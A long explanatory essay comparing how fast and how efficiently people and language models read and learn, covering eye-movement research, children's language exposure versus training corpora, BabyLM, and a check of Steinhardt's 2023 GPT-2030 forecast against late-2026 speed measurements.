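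The apps also stop readers from going back, which tends to make comprehension worse. Eye-tracking research suggests that looking back helps readers understand. *Regressions during Reading* describes an analysis of people reading stories in which going back over earlier text was strongly associated with comprehension, while how long the eyes rested and how far they jumped forward were only weakly associated with it. In *Reading Speed, Comprehension and Eye Movements While Reading Japanese Novels*, untrained readers who looked back at previous lines more often also scored higher. These are correlations, and careful readers may both look back more and understand more for some other reason. But they are consistent with the drop in comprehension that tends to occur when an app prevents looking back.

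People who claim to read at extraordinary speeds usually know a lot about the subject already. Rayner and colleagues found that speed readers who lack that knowledge often remember little of the text and can't answer substantive questions about it. The most effective "speed readers" are good skimmers who use what they know to pick out the key points. Ordinary skimmers are less selective. In *One page of text*, people who skimmed moved their eyes in longer jumps, reread very little and understood less, and they spread their reduced attention fairly evenly over the page instead of focusing on the important parts.

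### A lifetime of reading

At 238 words a minute, a 90,000-word book takes about 6.3 hours to read. An hour of reading a day is 14,280 words. Over 60 years, that comes to about 313 million words, or roughly 3,500 books of this length.

Scientists read a lot for work but cover only a small part of what is published. Tenopir, King and colleagues surveyed academics at five American universities in 2012 for *Scholarly article seeking, reading, and use* (2015). On average, respondents reported reading about 21 articles beyond the abstract in the past month and spending 32 minutes on each. That is about 250 articles a year. The estimate is uncertain because fewer than 8% of the academics replied and they relied on memory. A few very high answers also raise the average. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Scientists Reading Less?* (2014) cites a respondent in the 2005 survey who claimed 255 articles in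 a month. The median in 2012 was 15 a month, or 180 a year.

The time scientists spend reading articles seems to have changed much less than the number they read. In 1977, they reported reading 150 articles a year at 48 minutes each, or 120 hours. In 2012, a comparable group, which left out the humanities, reported 264 articles at 31 minutes each, or about 135 hours. That is about 75% more articles in about 13% more time. The number was higher in 2005, at 281, and Tenopir told Scientific American that people had probably reached the limit of the time they have for reading articles. The fall from 281 to 264 may not reflect a real change, because the data are so uneven. The roughly constant hours over 35 years are better evidence for her explanation.

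At 238 words a minute, a person can read about 7,600 words in 32 minutes, enough to get through a fairly long paper once without pausing over the equations. In a hypothetical field with 10,000 new papers a year, someone who reads 250 misses 97.5% of them. Choosing well therefore matters more than reading fast, and scientists usually have some information to guide their choice. About three quarters of the respondents already knew the information in the last article they read before reading it, often from a citation in another article or a talk with colleagues.

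### How a model takes in a book

A language model can process its input in parallel. It has a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer updates the representation of every token using the tokens before it. These updates need only the output of the layer below, so the hardware can do them all at once. *VSPrefill* (2026) describes the process as a single parallel pass over the whole input. The number of sequential steps is therefore roughly the number of layers, whether the text is a paragraph or a novel. By comparison, a person reading a 90,000-word book stops their eyes about 90,000 times, one after another.

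The total work still grows faster than the length of the text. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. A book of 90,000 words is about 120,000 tokens, which requires about 7 billion comparisons in every layer.

*UniPrefill* (2026) includes timings for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, running on eight processors. The model took in about 39,000 tokens a second from texts of 32,000 tokens and about 21,000 a second from texts of 128,000. At the lower speed, the book would take it just under six seconds, which is about 4,000 times as fast as a person. A lifetime's reading of 313 million words would take five and a half hours, one book at a time, and the 10,000 papers of the hypothetical field would take about 45 minutes. *UniPrefill* also proposes a technique that skips part of the computation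 and roughly doubles the speed on the longest texts.

Very long texts are much slower to process. In the *VSPrefill* tests, a model half that size, on different hardware, took about 65 seconds to process 256,000 tokens and spent nine tenths of that time comparing them with one another. For a million tokens, the comparisons alone took more than an hour. Comparing four times as many tokens should take about sixteen times as long, or a quarter of an hour, so something else must also have slowed the model, perhaps a shortage of memory.

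Hardware can eliminate a model's speed advantage over human readers. In *Cascadia* (2026), a model more than a hundred times larger than Llama-3.1-8B ran on eleven linked personal computers. It read short texts at 54 tokens a second, about ten times as fast as a person. Given 128,000 tokens, it had not produced the first token of its answer when the test ended after six hours. A person would need about 6.7 hours to read the same text, possibly less time than the model.

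A reported speed can also be far too high. Software for running models often stores the results of processing a text and reuses them if the same text comes up again. In *Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026), this reuse produced an apparent input speed of 518,067 tokens a second, though the model was not reading the text at all. The experimenters discarded the figure and measured again with passages the model had not yet processed.

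Timings of small open models are only a rough guide to the speed of the large commercial models of late 2026. Outsiders can't inspect the hardware those models run on, and users see only the wait for the first word, which may include time in a queue and time spent writing intermediate steps before the answer. Context length, the most text a model can hold at once, is easier to test from outside. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports tests of three commercial models from earlier in the year, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, with texts of up to 365,000 tokens, or about three books of 90,000 words.

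### What the model does with the book

Models can take in a text within seconds but often fail to use it well. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tests models on tasks they carry out with software tools, using increasingly long descriptions of the environment. With descriptions of 8,000 tokens, most models got more than 70% of the tasks right, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, got 96%. Accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew longer. From about 32,000 tokens, the leading commercial models pulled ahead of the open ones, and with the longest descriptions they were two to three times as accurate. Longer descriptions also give models more to search through with their tools, so poor reading explains only part of the drop.

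*SagaScale* (2026) tests models with questions about whole novels. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens, which would take a person about twelve hours to read at the usual speed for fiction. Most of the 12 models tested struggled, though Gemini 2.5 Pro did well. A right answer doesn't prove that a model used the novel, because the question-writing software drew on outside sources such as Wikipedia, and the model may have learned the plot from the same pages during training.

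The *PredicateLongBench* results suggest that length is only part of the problem. Several models did well on its easier questions, but all did much worse as the questions became harder. The texts in the artificial tasks were all 128,000 tokens long, so longer texts can't explain the drop there. All the models in these three tests now have successors, which may do better.

Part of the difficulty may be that, in most current language models, the representation of an early page can't draw on anything that comes later. Suppose a passing remark on page 10 of a detective novel proves on page 300 to be the vital clue. A person can reread page 10 with the murder in mind. The model can refer back to what it stored about page 10, but it computed that before it reached the murder in the text. To process the page afresh, it needs to receive the text again or write out its reasoning, and generating text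 is slow.

Taking in a text also doesn't change the model, which is the same as before once its operator clears the text from the context. Murphy and colleagues' students, by contrast, still retained about three quarters of what they had learned from the lectures after a week, judging by the scores at normal speed (18 of the 24 points).

A specialist with a question to answer would read selectively. Given 20 papers that might be relevant, the specialist could read the abstracts in about 20 minutes, then read two of the papers in another hour. A model could take in all 20 papers in a few seconds, which is far faster even than someone who skips most of the text, so the comparison depends on who gives the better answer. The model might catch a detail in one of the 18 papers that the specialist put aside, while the specialist might know that one of the papers uses a discredited method, which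 none of the 20 mentions.

Models seem to be weaker at the kind of selection specialists do. *SagaScale* compares giving a model a whole novel with having a search program pick out passages or having the model search for them itself. Giving it the whole novel often worked better for the models tested, and could beat both other methods by a large margin. A scientist with 135 hours a year for articles, however, has to select. Nobody seems to have given experts and models the same papers and questions, which would show how much the experts' selection helps.

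## How much language a child and a model learn from

### Words by the age of twenty

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Michael Frank, 2023) estimates that a person has heard or read between 30 million and 400 million words by age 20. The high figure assumes a talkative home, where a child hears about a million words a month, or 240 million in 20 years. Reading two or three 100,000-word books a week from about age five adds nearly 200 million more. In the quietest homes, a child hears about 100,000 words a month, or 24 million in 20 years, which Frank gives as 30 million. The low figure includes no reading.

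The upper figure describes an avid reader who reads two or three books a week. That is about 13 million words a year, or two and a half hours of reading a day at 238 words a minute. The lower figure amounts to about 20 minutes of talk a day.

Models learn from far more. The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2025) put the training text of a large language model at 30 trillion tokens, or about 20 trillion words. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens, in 119 languages and dialects, for Qwen3, a family of models from 2025 that anyone can download. A person who read for eight hours every day at 238 words a minute would need about 480,000 years for LeCun's 20 trillion words and about 650,000 for Qwen3's 27 trillion. (LeCun's own slide has 450,000 years at 12 hours a day, but that figure fits eight hours. Twelve would give about 300,000.)

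By LeCun's figure, a model takes in 50,000 times as many words as Frank's avid reader and nearly 700,000 times as many as the child in the quietest home. Frank had found a gap of three to five orders of magnitude, using models such as GPT-3 and Chinchilla, which learned from half a trillion and one trillion tokens. The gap has grown since then because newer models are trained on larger corpora.

These ratios exaggerate how badly models learn, because a model learns more than a person does. The 20-year-old knows one or two languages and has some schooling, while Qwen3's corpus covers over a hundred languages, along with programming, law and chemistry. But Frank points out that even a child who hears very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school, and he thought a language model trained on so few words could not do anything similar.

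### LeCun's argument about the eyes

LeCun (2024) argues in *Objective-Driven AI* that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. He starts with a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would take 170,000 years to read that much text, a rate of about 11 bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have some two million fibres, and if each carries ten bytes a second, the eyes send the brain 20 megabytes a second. Over 16,000 hours that comes to about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, more than 50 times the model's training text. At that rate, a child receives as many bytes as the model's training text contains in about 300 waking hours, or roughly four weeks.

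LeCun concluded in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* that people learn most of what they know by observing the world and acting in it, and that what they learn in their first few years has nothing to do with language.

The estimate of ten bytes a second for each fibre is the weakest number in the calculation. LeCun's 2025 slide uses one byte a second, which cuts the child's total to 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. It also uses a larger corpus, at three bytes a token, which raises the model's total to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The child's total is then only about a quarter larger than the model's, down from 50 times as large. In LeCun's 2026 version of the argument, described in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the child's data and the internet's text are about equal in size.

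The lower rate has better support. The guinea-pig recordings that Xie and Alanwar cite imply a little over two megabytes a second for a person's two eyes, close to LeCun's later figure. His earlier figure is closer to the most the optic nerves could carry. The blog post *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* checks his sums and also gets about two megabytes a second. However, its estimate is probably not independent evidence, because it starts from 8.75 megabits a second per eye, exactly ten times what those recordings gave for a guinea pig's retina. According to the post, the real information content is probably orders of magnitude lower.

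Even if the byte counts are right, a byte of text and a byte of vision don't teach the same amount. Fridman objected that language is already compressed. The sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain" takes up about 50 bytes. The eyes deliver that much data in a 40,000th of a second, yet a child could watch kettles for years without learning this fact. LeCun replied that language describes the world only approximately, and that people plan physical tasks with mental models that have little to do with words. Both points seem partly right, and they apply to different kinds of knowledge.

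Blind people are a harder case for LeCun's argument. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that any comparison by sensory data should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the pictures that current models train on. Xie and Alanwar reproduce an old table that puts vision at 10⁷ bits a second, touch at 10⁶, and hearing and smell at 10⁵ each. By those figures, a child born blind misses about nine tenths of the usual sensory input but still learns to speak and reason. People born blind also know what animals look like, mostly from language, and agree with sighted people on most features apart from colour. So the volume of visual data can't be what makes children efficient learners. But blind children still have touch and hearing, so LeCun may be right that a learner needs some contact with the physical world.

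### What people keep

Zheng and Meister get a much smaller number by counting what a person could remember. Someone who absorbed ten bits a second nonstop for 100 years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under four gigabytes. They describe ten bits a second as the pace of a Speed Cards champion, but the champion managed 17.7, which would give seven gigabytes. Both figures are overestimates because they assume that people memorise at the same rate while asleep.

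LeCun counts the signals that arrive, while the estimate of ten bits a second covers the information that a person could pick out and retain, so the two figures are compatible. Over the same 16,000 waking hours, a child's eyes send about 115 terabytes at LeCun's lower rate, while ten bits a second comes to 72 megabytes.

A learner may need to observe a lot to retain a little. For example, it takes a couple of hundred tosses to be reasonably sure whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, and the result is one bit of information. A child may likewise need to watch thousands of objects fall to learn a few simple facts about falling. The four-gigabyte limit is therefore consistent with LeCun's claim that children need a great deal of observation, and his total doesn't show that they learn a great deal from it.

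The same distinction applies to models. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. That is about 2% of the 90 terabytes in LeCun's corpus, so the model couldn't store the text word for word without compressing it very heavily.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 how much people remember. He used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. He compared their scores with those of people who had never encountered the material, so that he could subtract what anyone could guess. He converted the difference into bits, divided it by the study time and got roughly two bits a second for most kinds of material. At that rate, a person would learn about 3 × 10⁹ bits in seventy years of waking life. Forgetting lowers the total, and Landauer's estimates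 were around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes.

He imagined that the brain stores each picture under a random code and recognises a picture when its code matches a stored one. Short codes would often match by accident. For example, someone who has seen 10,000 pictures and wrongly "recognises" one new picture in ten needs about 100,000 possible codes, which takes about 17 bits per code (2¹⁷ is about 131,000). The method gives the least information that could explain the test score. It doesn't measure how much space the brain uses, and a person may also remember things the test didn't cover.

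In 2019, Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi applied similar reasoning to a single subject, the English language, and arrived at about 12.5 million bits, or 1.5 megabytes. They worked through the parts of a language one by one:

| What a speaker knows | Bits | How they estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | about 50 sounds, at 15 bits each |
| Forms of words | 400,000 | how unpredictable the sounds are in a vocabulary of 40,000 words |
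| Meanings of words | 12 million | about 300 bits to place each word among related meanings |
| How common words are | 80,000 | about two bits a word, from people's guesses |
| Grammar | 700 | choosing the right structure for example sentences from all the possible ones |

Word meaning makes up nearly all of the total and is also the least certain part. Estimates of the total range from about 0.8 million to 40 million bits. The best guess works out to 1,900 bits a day for 18 years. At ten bits a second, that would take a little over three minutes a day.

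These figures and the earlier ones fit together as follows:

| Quantity | Bytes | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from the eyes by age four, LeCun's two figures | 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ | input |
| Training text of a large model | 9 × 10¹³ | input |
| Strengths of all the connections in a brain | 5 × 10¹³ | storage space |
| Lifetime limit at ten bits a second | 4 × 10⁹ | most that a person could retain |
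| Human genome | 8 × 10⁸ | most that a person could inherit |
| Landauer's lifetime estimate | 10⁸ | retained |
| Knowledge of English | 1.5 × 10⁶ | retained |

The storage and genome figures also come from Zheng and Meister, who allow five bits for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ connections between neurons and two bits for each of the genome's three billion bases. By these estimates, the brain has about 10,000 times the storage it ever needs, which they think leaves room for very wasteful storage methods.

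### Models trained on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests how well a language model can do when trained on roughly as many words as a child hears. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), it began in 2023 to find training methods that need less data and to produce models similar enough to people that researchers can study human learning by experimenting on them. Entrants train a model on fewer than 100 million words in the "Strict" track and fewer than 10 million in "Strict-Small". By the age of eight, a child hears 100 million words in Frank's most talkative homes and 10 million in the quietest.

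The conditions are easier than a child's in some ways. Entrants may go through the text ten times and use unlimited computing power, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). Ten passes over 100 million words make a billion words, more than twice what Frank's avid reader has had by age 20. The text is also unlike most children's experience. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the first contest's text was of a kind that children might plausibly encounter, and the rest came from other high-quality sources such as Wikipedia.

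Much of the scoring concerns grammar. A common test, BLiMP, gives the model pairs of sentences such as "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep" and checks whether it assigns the correct one a higher probability. The organisers reported that the winners of the first contest did better on its tests than models trained on trillions of words. In the second contest, the most successful approach trained models both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. Entries that used more computing power also tended to score higher, so more computing power can apparently make up for some of the missing data.

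The third contest, in 2025, ranked entries separately on language tasks and on similarity to people. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track was AMLM, which learns by filling in hidden words and changes which words it hides as training proceeds. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth contest with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese.

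These results show that learning a language's grammar takes far fewer than a trillion words, which fits Mollica and Piantadosi's very small estimate for grammar. They don't show that a model can learn to reason from 100 million words. Frank mentions small models that write surprisingly competent children's stories after training on a limited vocabulary, but their training stories were written by a large language model that had itself trained on far more text.

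### Why people need less

Frank offers three explanations for people's better sample efficiency, and they may all be partly true. The first is evolution, which may have given infants a basic grasp of objects, agents and events, or a brain that picks these things up quickly. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, call the history of life the training data of natural intelligence and put it at some 10⁵⁰ chemical operations, compared with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bits for a language model's corpus. The two numbers aren't comparable, because a chemical bond forming in a bacterium isn't data in the same sense as a word on a page. What a child inherits through DNA has to fit in the genome, which holds at most 0.8 gigabytes, about six times Landauer's estimate of what a person learns in a lifetime. Most of the genome probably has little to do with how the brain is wired, but it could still hold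 plenty of information that helps infants learn.

Frank's second explanation is that children's senses connect words to things. The evidence from blind people suggests that vision, at least, isn't essential. In the second BabyLM contest, no entry in the track for models that learn from both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models. This result is weak evidence against the explanation, because a still picture with a caption is a poor substitute for handling a cup while someone names it.

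Social interaction is a third possible explanation for why children need less language than models. Adults simplify what they say to children, talk about what is in front of them and respond to what they do. Simpler language doesn't seem to explain much by itself, since models trained on speech to children do no better than models trained on the same amount of some other kinds of text. The interaction may matter more, because it lets children influence what they hear next.

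Children also choose some of their own data. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes babies of about eight months who throw toy after toy from a highchair and watch them fall. Most six-month-olds don't yet expect every object to fall, but ten-month-olds do. Choosing what to try can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose identical ropes all break at the same load, somewhere between 1 and 1,000 kilograms. A tester who chooses the loads can start at 500, halve the remaining range each time and find the breaking point to the kilogram in ten tests. With random loads, the tester would typically need more than a thousand. A model that learns by predicting a fixed body of text is closer to the tester using random loads.

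The last possibility is that the brain has a better way of learning. LeCun's favourite example is the 17-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours, though that teenager has also spent some 17 years watching things move and judging distances. Frank warns that unequal tests may also account for part of the gap, since researchers give models complex reasoning problems but give children simple tasks and a lot of help. He still expects a gap under fairer tests, because adults could pass most of the models' tests after far less language. No experiment so far has separated the effect of a better learning method from the advantages people already have when they start learning a task.

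### Whether a machine has to match it

A company needs to train a model only once and can then copy it. Divided among a million copies, 480,000 years of reading comes to less than six months each, whereas every child has to start from scratch. Copies could in principle also pool what each learns later. On this view, a model's owner can tolerate its poor sample efficiency as long as there is enough data.

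There may not be enough text to keep enlarging training corpora. The Next Web gives LeCun's figure for all the text on the internet as about 10¹⁴ bytes, and his figure for one model's training text is 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. If both are roughly right, developers can't make the corpus ten times larger by collecting more internet text. Frank warned in 2023 that developers might run out of good text, and suggested that models could learn more like people instead.

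Video is more plentiful than text. LeCun notes that people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every 30 minutes, as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. But video is hard to learn from because a model can't assign a probability to every possible next frame, as it can to every possible next word. Frames contain details that nobody could predict, such as the pattern on a carpet that the camera hasn't reached yet. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun therefore proposes that models learn to predict a simplified description of the scene that leaves out whatever is unpredictable. Machines can also produce their own data by practising games and some other tasks whose results can be checked.

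A trained model is also a much better learner than an untrained one. It can often do a new task without further training if its instructions include a few examples. Frank notes that this ability seems to appear only after training on very large amounts of text. Training on the corpus may therefore give a model some of what evolution and childhood give a person. For research, the comparison that matters is how quickly each learns something new afterwards.

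### Fields where little has been written

That comparison matters most in a new field. If the field has 30 papers of 8,000 words each, a specialist could read all 240,000 words in about 17 hours. Those papers would make up one part in 80 million of the corpus for a model trained on 20 trillion words, and they would be less than a fortieth of the word limit of the smallest BabyLM track. No model could learn the field from those papers alone. Like the specialist, it must have learned most of what it needs elsewhere.

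A model could take in all 30 papers at once, since they total about 320,000 tokens, but models often use texts of that length poorly. Developers could also train it further on the field's data. When Manyika asked about sciences with sparse data, LeCun said he hoped that a general model trained on plenty of data from other sources would need only a little adjustment for a particular experiment, as long as the form of the data did not vary too widely between sources. He also noted that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, so a general model of this kind is still mostly a hope.

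This presumably works better the more the new field resembles older ones. A new branch of algebra uses the same logic as the rest of mathematics, and a model can make up examples and check them. A newly discovered organism may not follow the rules that biologists learned from other organisms, and they can only find out by doing experiments. Each result takes time and money, so a learner that needs ten results has a large advantage over one that needs a thousand, even if the second reads much faster.

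## A 2023 forecast of models that think at five times human speed

In the June 2023 essay *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted that a typical large model of 2030, which he called GPT2030, would think at five times human speed. The compute used to train it would be enough to run copies that did the equivalent of 1.8 million years of human work, and together the copies would learn as much in a day as a human would in 2,500 years. Steinhardt extrapolated measured trends because people who guess at improvements to the latest model tend to underestimate the next one. Each number depends on several assumptions, some of which can be checked against measurements from late 2026.

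### The speed of human thought

Steinhardt considered five estimates of human speed. He took talking to be 160 words a minute, reading 300 and listening about 400. The other two came from a paper by Korba (2016) on the speed of thought. People tend to think in flashes of a few words rather than in complete sentences. Counting only the words in the flashes ("elliptic" thought) gives 380 words a minute, and counting the full sentences they stand for ("extended" thought) gives about 4,200. Three of the five estimates lay between 300 and 400, so Steinhardt settled on 380. At four tokens for every three words, that is about 500 tokens a minute, or a little over eight a second.

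The three figures agree less closely than they seem to. Brysbaert's average for reading non-fiction is 238 words a minute, and Kuperman and colleagues' listeners understood much less at 315 words a minute than at 270. Of the three, only the elliptic figure remains near 380.

Using the rate for elliptic thought also makes models look faster relative to people. Models write in full sentences, so extended thought is arguably the fairer comparison, and at 4,200 words a minute a person produces 93 tokens a second. But at seven bits a word this would be 490 bits a second, about eight times the highest rate that psychologists have measured for deliberate behaviour. Thinkers can presumably fill in most of the extra words from the elliptic thought, so those words carry little information. The word rate for extended thought is still ten times the elliptic rate, so the choice between them affects every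 multiple of human speed in the forecast.

### Measuring GPT-4

Lev McKinney ran the speed tests for Steinhardt in early April 2023. He asked each model to count upwards from 1, stopped it after a set number of tokens between 100 and 1,900, and fitted a line to the times so that the fixed startup delay didn't affect the result. GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human figure. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 produced 1,641, about three times as many. In a family of open models, a model ten times larger ran about four times slower.

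These speeds change over time. GPT-4 was already nearly 50% faster by the time the essay appeared, while a later version slowed from about 3,000 tokens a minute shortly after release to 1,200.

Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, or 42 tokens a second. He gave a one-in-four chance of less than half human speed and the same chance of more than 20 times. He chose five because he thought speed beyond roughly that point would bring little practical benefit. That reason has since become less convincing. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, operators used to consider ten tokens a second fast enough because a person was reading along. Models now reason at length before they answer and work through many steps with software tools, so nobody reads most of what they write and extra speed is worth paying for.

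### Why a billion ticks a second gives fifty tokens

Ege Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that a computer chip's clock speed should not be compared with the firing rate of the brain's nerve cells, because a single clock tick accomplishes almost nothing useful. People often use this comparison to argue for multiples much larger than five. A chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second and a nerve cell fires between one and a hundred times a second, so the ratio is at least ten million.

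A model produces each token by multiplying its internal representation of the text by a series of large grids of numbers, called matrices. On an A100, a widely used AI chip, any matrix multiplication takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100. A typical large model has around 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and these must run in sequence. So a token takes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens a second. The chip can process many conversations at once, but this doesn't speed up any one of them.

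Fifty tokens a second is six times human speed by Steinhardt's standard, close to his median. But he had calculated a much higher speed in 2022, in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*. He estimated that each multiplication would take four to five microseconds, so a token requiring 160 multiplications would take 0.7 milliseconds, which allows about 1,400 tokens a second. The two calculations describe different ways of running a model. Erdil's multiplications are large enough to use a chip efficiently, whereas Steinhardt split each one among hundreds of chips or more.

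### Exchanging copies for speed

An operator can therefore make each copy of a model faster by running fewer copies. In Steinhardt's scheme, each chip holds one square block of a matrix and applies it to a batch of tokens from different conversations. Batching saves time because loading the block from memory takes as long for one token as for hundreds. If the operator makes both the side of the block and the batch k times smaller, each chip has k³ times less arithmetic to do. But the chip also spends more of its time waiting for data, which reduces its efficiency by a factor of k, so it finishes k² times faster.

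The smaller blocks require k² times as many chips for each model, and each set of chips serves 1/k as many conversations. The operator therefore gives up k³ copies for one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, 125 copies at five times human speed become one copy at 125 times human speed, and the total work per second falls to a fifth.

This trade can be worthwhile for problems that can't be split among copies. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that some classes of problem require more sequential steps, which extra parallel computing can't replace.

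The exchange has a limit because chips that share a multiplication have to combine their results, which takes time. Steinhardt allowed one or two microseconds for this delay and left the limit out of his formula. According to Epoch AI, one standard way of combining results takes at least 30 microseconds on a machine with H100 chips, the A100's successor, even for a single byte. If a model had to pause that long 200 times per token, the pauses alone would limit it to about 170 tokens a second. Epoch AI considers such delays a crucial reason that models don't run much faster.

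Speculative decoding is one way around the problem. A quick method drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This can double the speed at no extra cost. Checking a draft is faster than writing one because the model can process the tokens in parallel, as it does when reading.

### 1.8 million years of work

Steinhardt estimated the number of copies from the amount of computation used in training, since a company that has just trained a model still has the chips. GPT-3, a 2020 model, took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ to produce a token. The computation used to train it could therefore produce about 900 billion tokens. A person thinking continuously at 500 tokens a minute would need 3,400 years to produce that many.

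For 2030, Steinhardt projected a training run of 10²⁸ operations, some 33,000 times GPT-3's. The usual rule is to divide additional computation between a larger model and more text, so that the model's size, and with it the computation per token, grows with the square root of the total. The number of tokens the same total can generate then also grows with the square root, or about 180 times, which gives 620,000 years. Correcting for GPT-3's size, which was about four times too large for the computation used to train it, gives 2.5 million years. Steinhardt lowered the estimate to 1.8 million, partly because developers might run out of text, and gave a range of 400,000 to 10 million.

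Steinhardt added that GPT2030, at five times human speed, could finish all this work in 2.4 months. But running the copies faster doesn't reduce the total arithmetic. If the chips work as efficiently as they did in training, the work takes as long as the training did. The claim therefore holds if training took 2.4 months. If training took longer, the company needs more chips, and elsewhere in the essay Steinhardt allows up to 1.2 years for training. One reader estimates that about 40 million people working ordinary hours could do the same work in 2.4 months, which is more than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers.

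The essay also gives the wrong number of faster copies. Steinhardt wrote that a fifth as many copies could run at 125 times human speed, so 360,000 agents would each do a year's work in three days. By his own rule, the number of copies falls by a factor of 125, from 1.8 million to 14,400. Those copies would do 14,400 years of work in three days and would need the full 2.4 months to do 360,000 years of work. Tom Davidson, who had made a similar forecast, spotted the error.

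Steinhardt described GPT2030 as a "sped-up worker" with strengths and weaknesses unlike a person's, so he did not think its years of work would be interchangeable with human years. He expected it to run for several human-equivalent days before someone had to reset or redirect it. At five times human speed, that means an interruption every several hours. He expected the largest effects in fields such as mathematics, where the work is mostly thinking and writing and people can tell when a proof is finished.

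### 2,500 years of learning in a day

The third part of the forecast is that copies of a model can share what they learn, an argument Steinhardt credits to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. When a copy learns from an experience, the numbers that make up the model change slightly. Because all copies have the same numbers, a central server can average the changes from every copy and apply the result to all of them. Each copy then benefits from the others' experience, whereas people have to explain what they learned to each other in words.

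A million copies learning at human speed would gain a million days of experience in a day, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounded to 2,500. He chose a million because the chips used for training could run 1.5 million copies at human speed and because demand seemed sufficient. He guessed that ChatGPT's 13 million daily users in January 2023 received about 50,000 person-days of text a day, and he thought twentyfold growth was plausible.

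One objection is that the copies would repeat one another's learning. If a thousand users ask for help with the same spreadsheet formula, the model does not learn a thousand different lessons. Steinhardt anticipated this, replying that developers routinely average over batches in the millions and lose little by it as long as the batch stays below a certain critical size. His reply holds for the mechanics of updating the model. At 500 tokens a minute each, a million copies produce about eight million tokens a second, so the server could update the model every second or so and no copy would work from old lessons for long.

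It works less well for the content. One reader of the essay pointed out that people who are learning look for gaps in their knowledge and pursue a subject in depth for years, while a model that learns from its users gets whatever they ask. Users also tend to ask about things they expect it to do well, so it gets the least practice where it is weakest. The example of the breaking ropes has the same difference, between choosing the loads and taking random ones. A company could reduce the problem by giving copies different assignments, but a person or model would have to choose good ones.

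The figure of 2,500 years is also less impressive compared with how much text models already read. At 380 words a minute, a million copies would read about 550 billion words a day. That is under 3% of the 20 trillion words LeCun gives for a large model's training text. A person would need 480,000 years to read that text, but nobody thinks the model has learned as much as a person would in that time. Experience with feedback probably teaches more per word than plain text does, since it shows whether the model's own attempts worked, but how much more is the open question in this part of the forecast.

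### Generation speeds in late 2026

In late October 2026, the *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, listed output speeds of 79 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 97 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, both at their highest settings, and 83 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. These speeds are ten to twelve times human speed by Steinhardt's standard, and about twice his median for 2030, though still within his range. If human thought runs at 4,200 words a minute, the three models are roughly as fast as people.

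Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* explains that the speed is measured only while tokens are arriving. Before that, the user waits while the model reasons in mostly hidden tokens. The same model can reason for longer or shorter periods, and GPT-6 Astra's settings show how its score changes with reasoning time. The score is its result on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests, and the times are for an answer of about 500 tokens.

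| Setting | Score | Tokens a second | Wait before the answer (seconds) | Total time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 58 | 2 | 11 |
| Medium | 51 | 58 | 4 | 12 |
| High | 55 | 62 | 38 | 46 |
| Extra high | 55 | 64 | 128 | 136 |
| Maximum | 57 | 79 | 237 | 244 |

Going from low to medium adds eight points and takes less than two seconds longer, while going from high to maximum adds two points and takes more than three minutes longer.

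Claude Opus 5.5 takes even longer to start answering at its maximum, 644 seconds. If it generates 97 tokens a second throughout, it produces about 62,000 hidden tokens before an answer of 500. That works out to about 35 words of answer a minute, less than a third of the typist's 120. But a person producing 500 tokens a minute would need about two hours to match all the tokens it generates in 11 minutes. Which figure is relevant depends on how long a specialist would take to write an equally good answer, and the leaderboard doesn't measure that.

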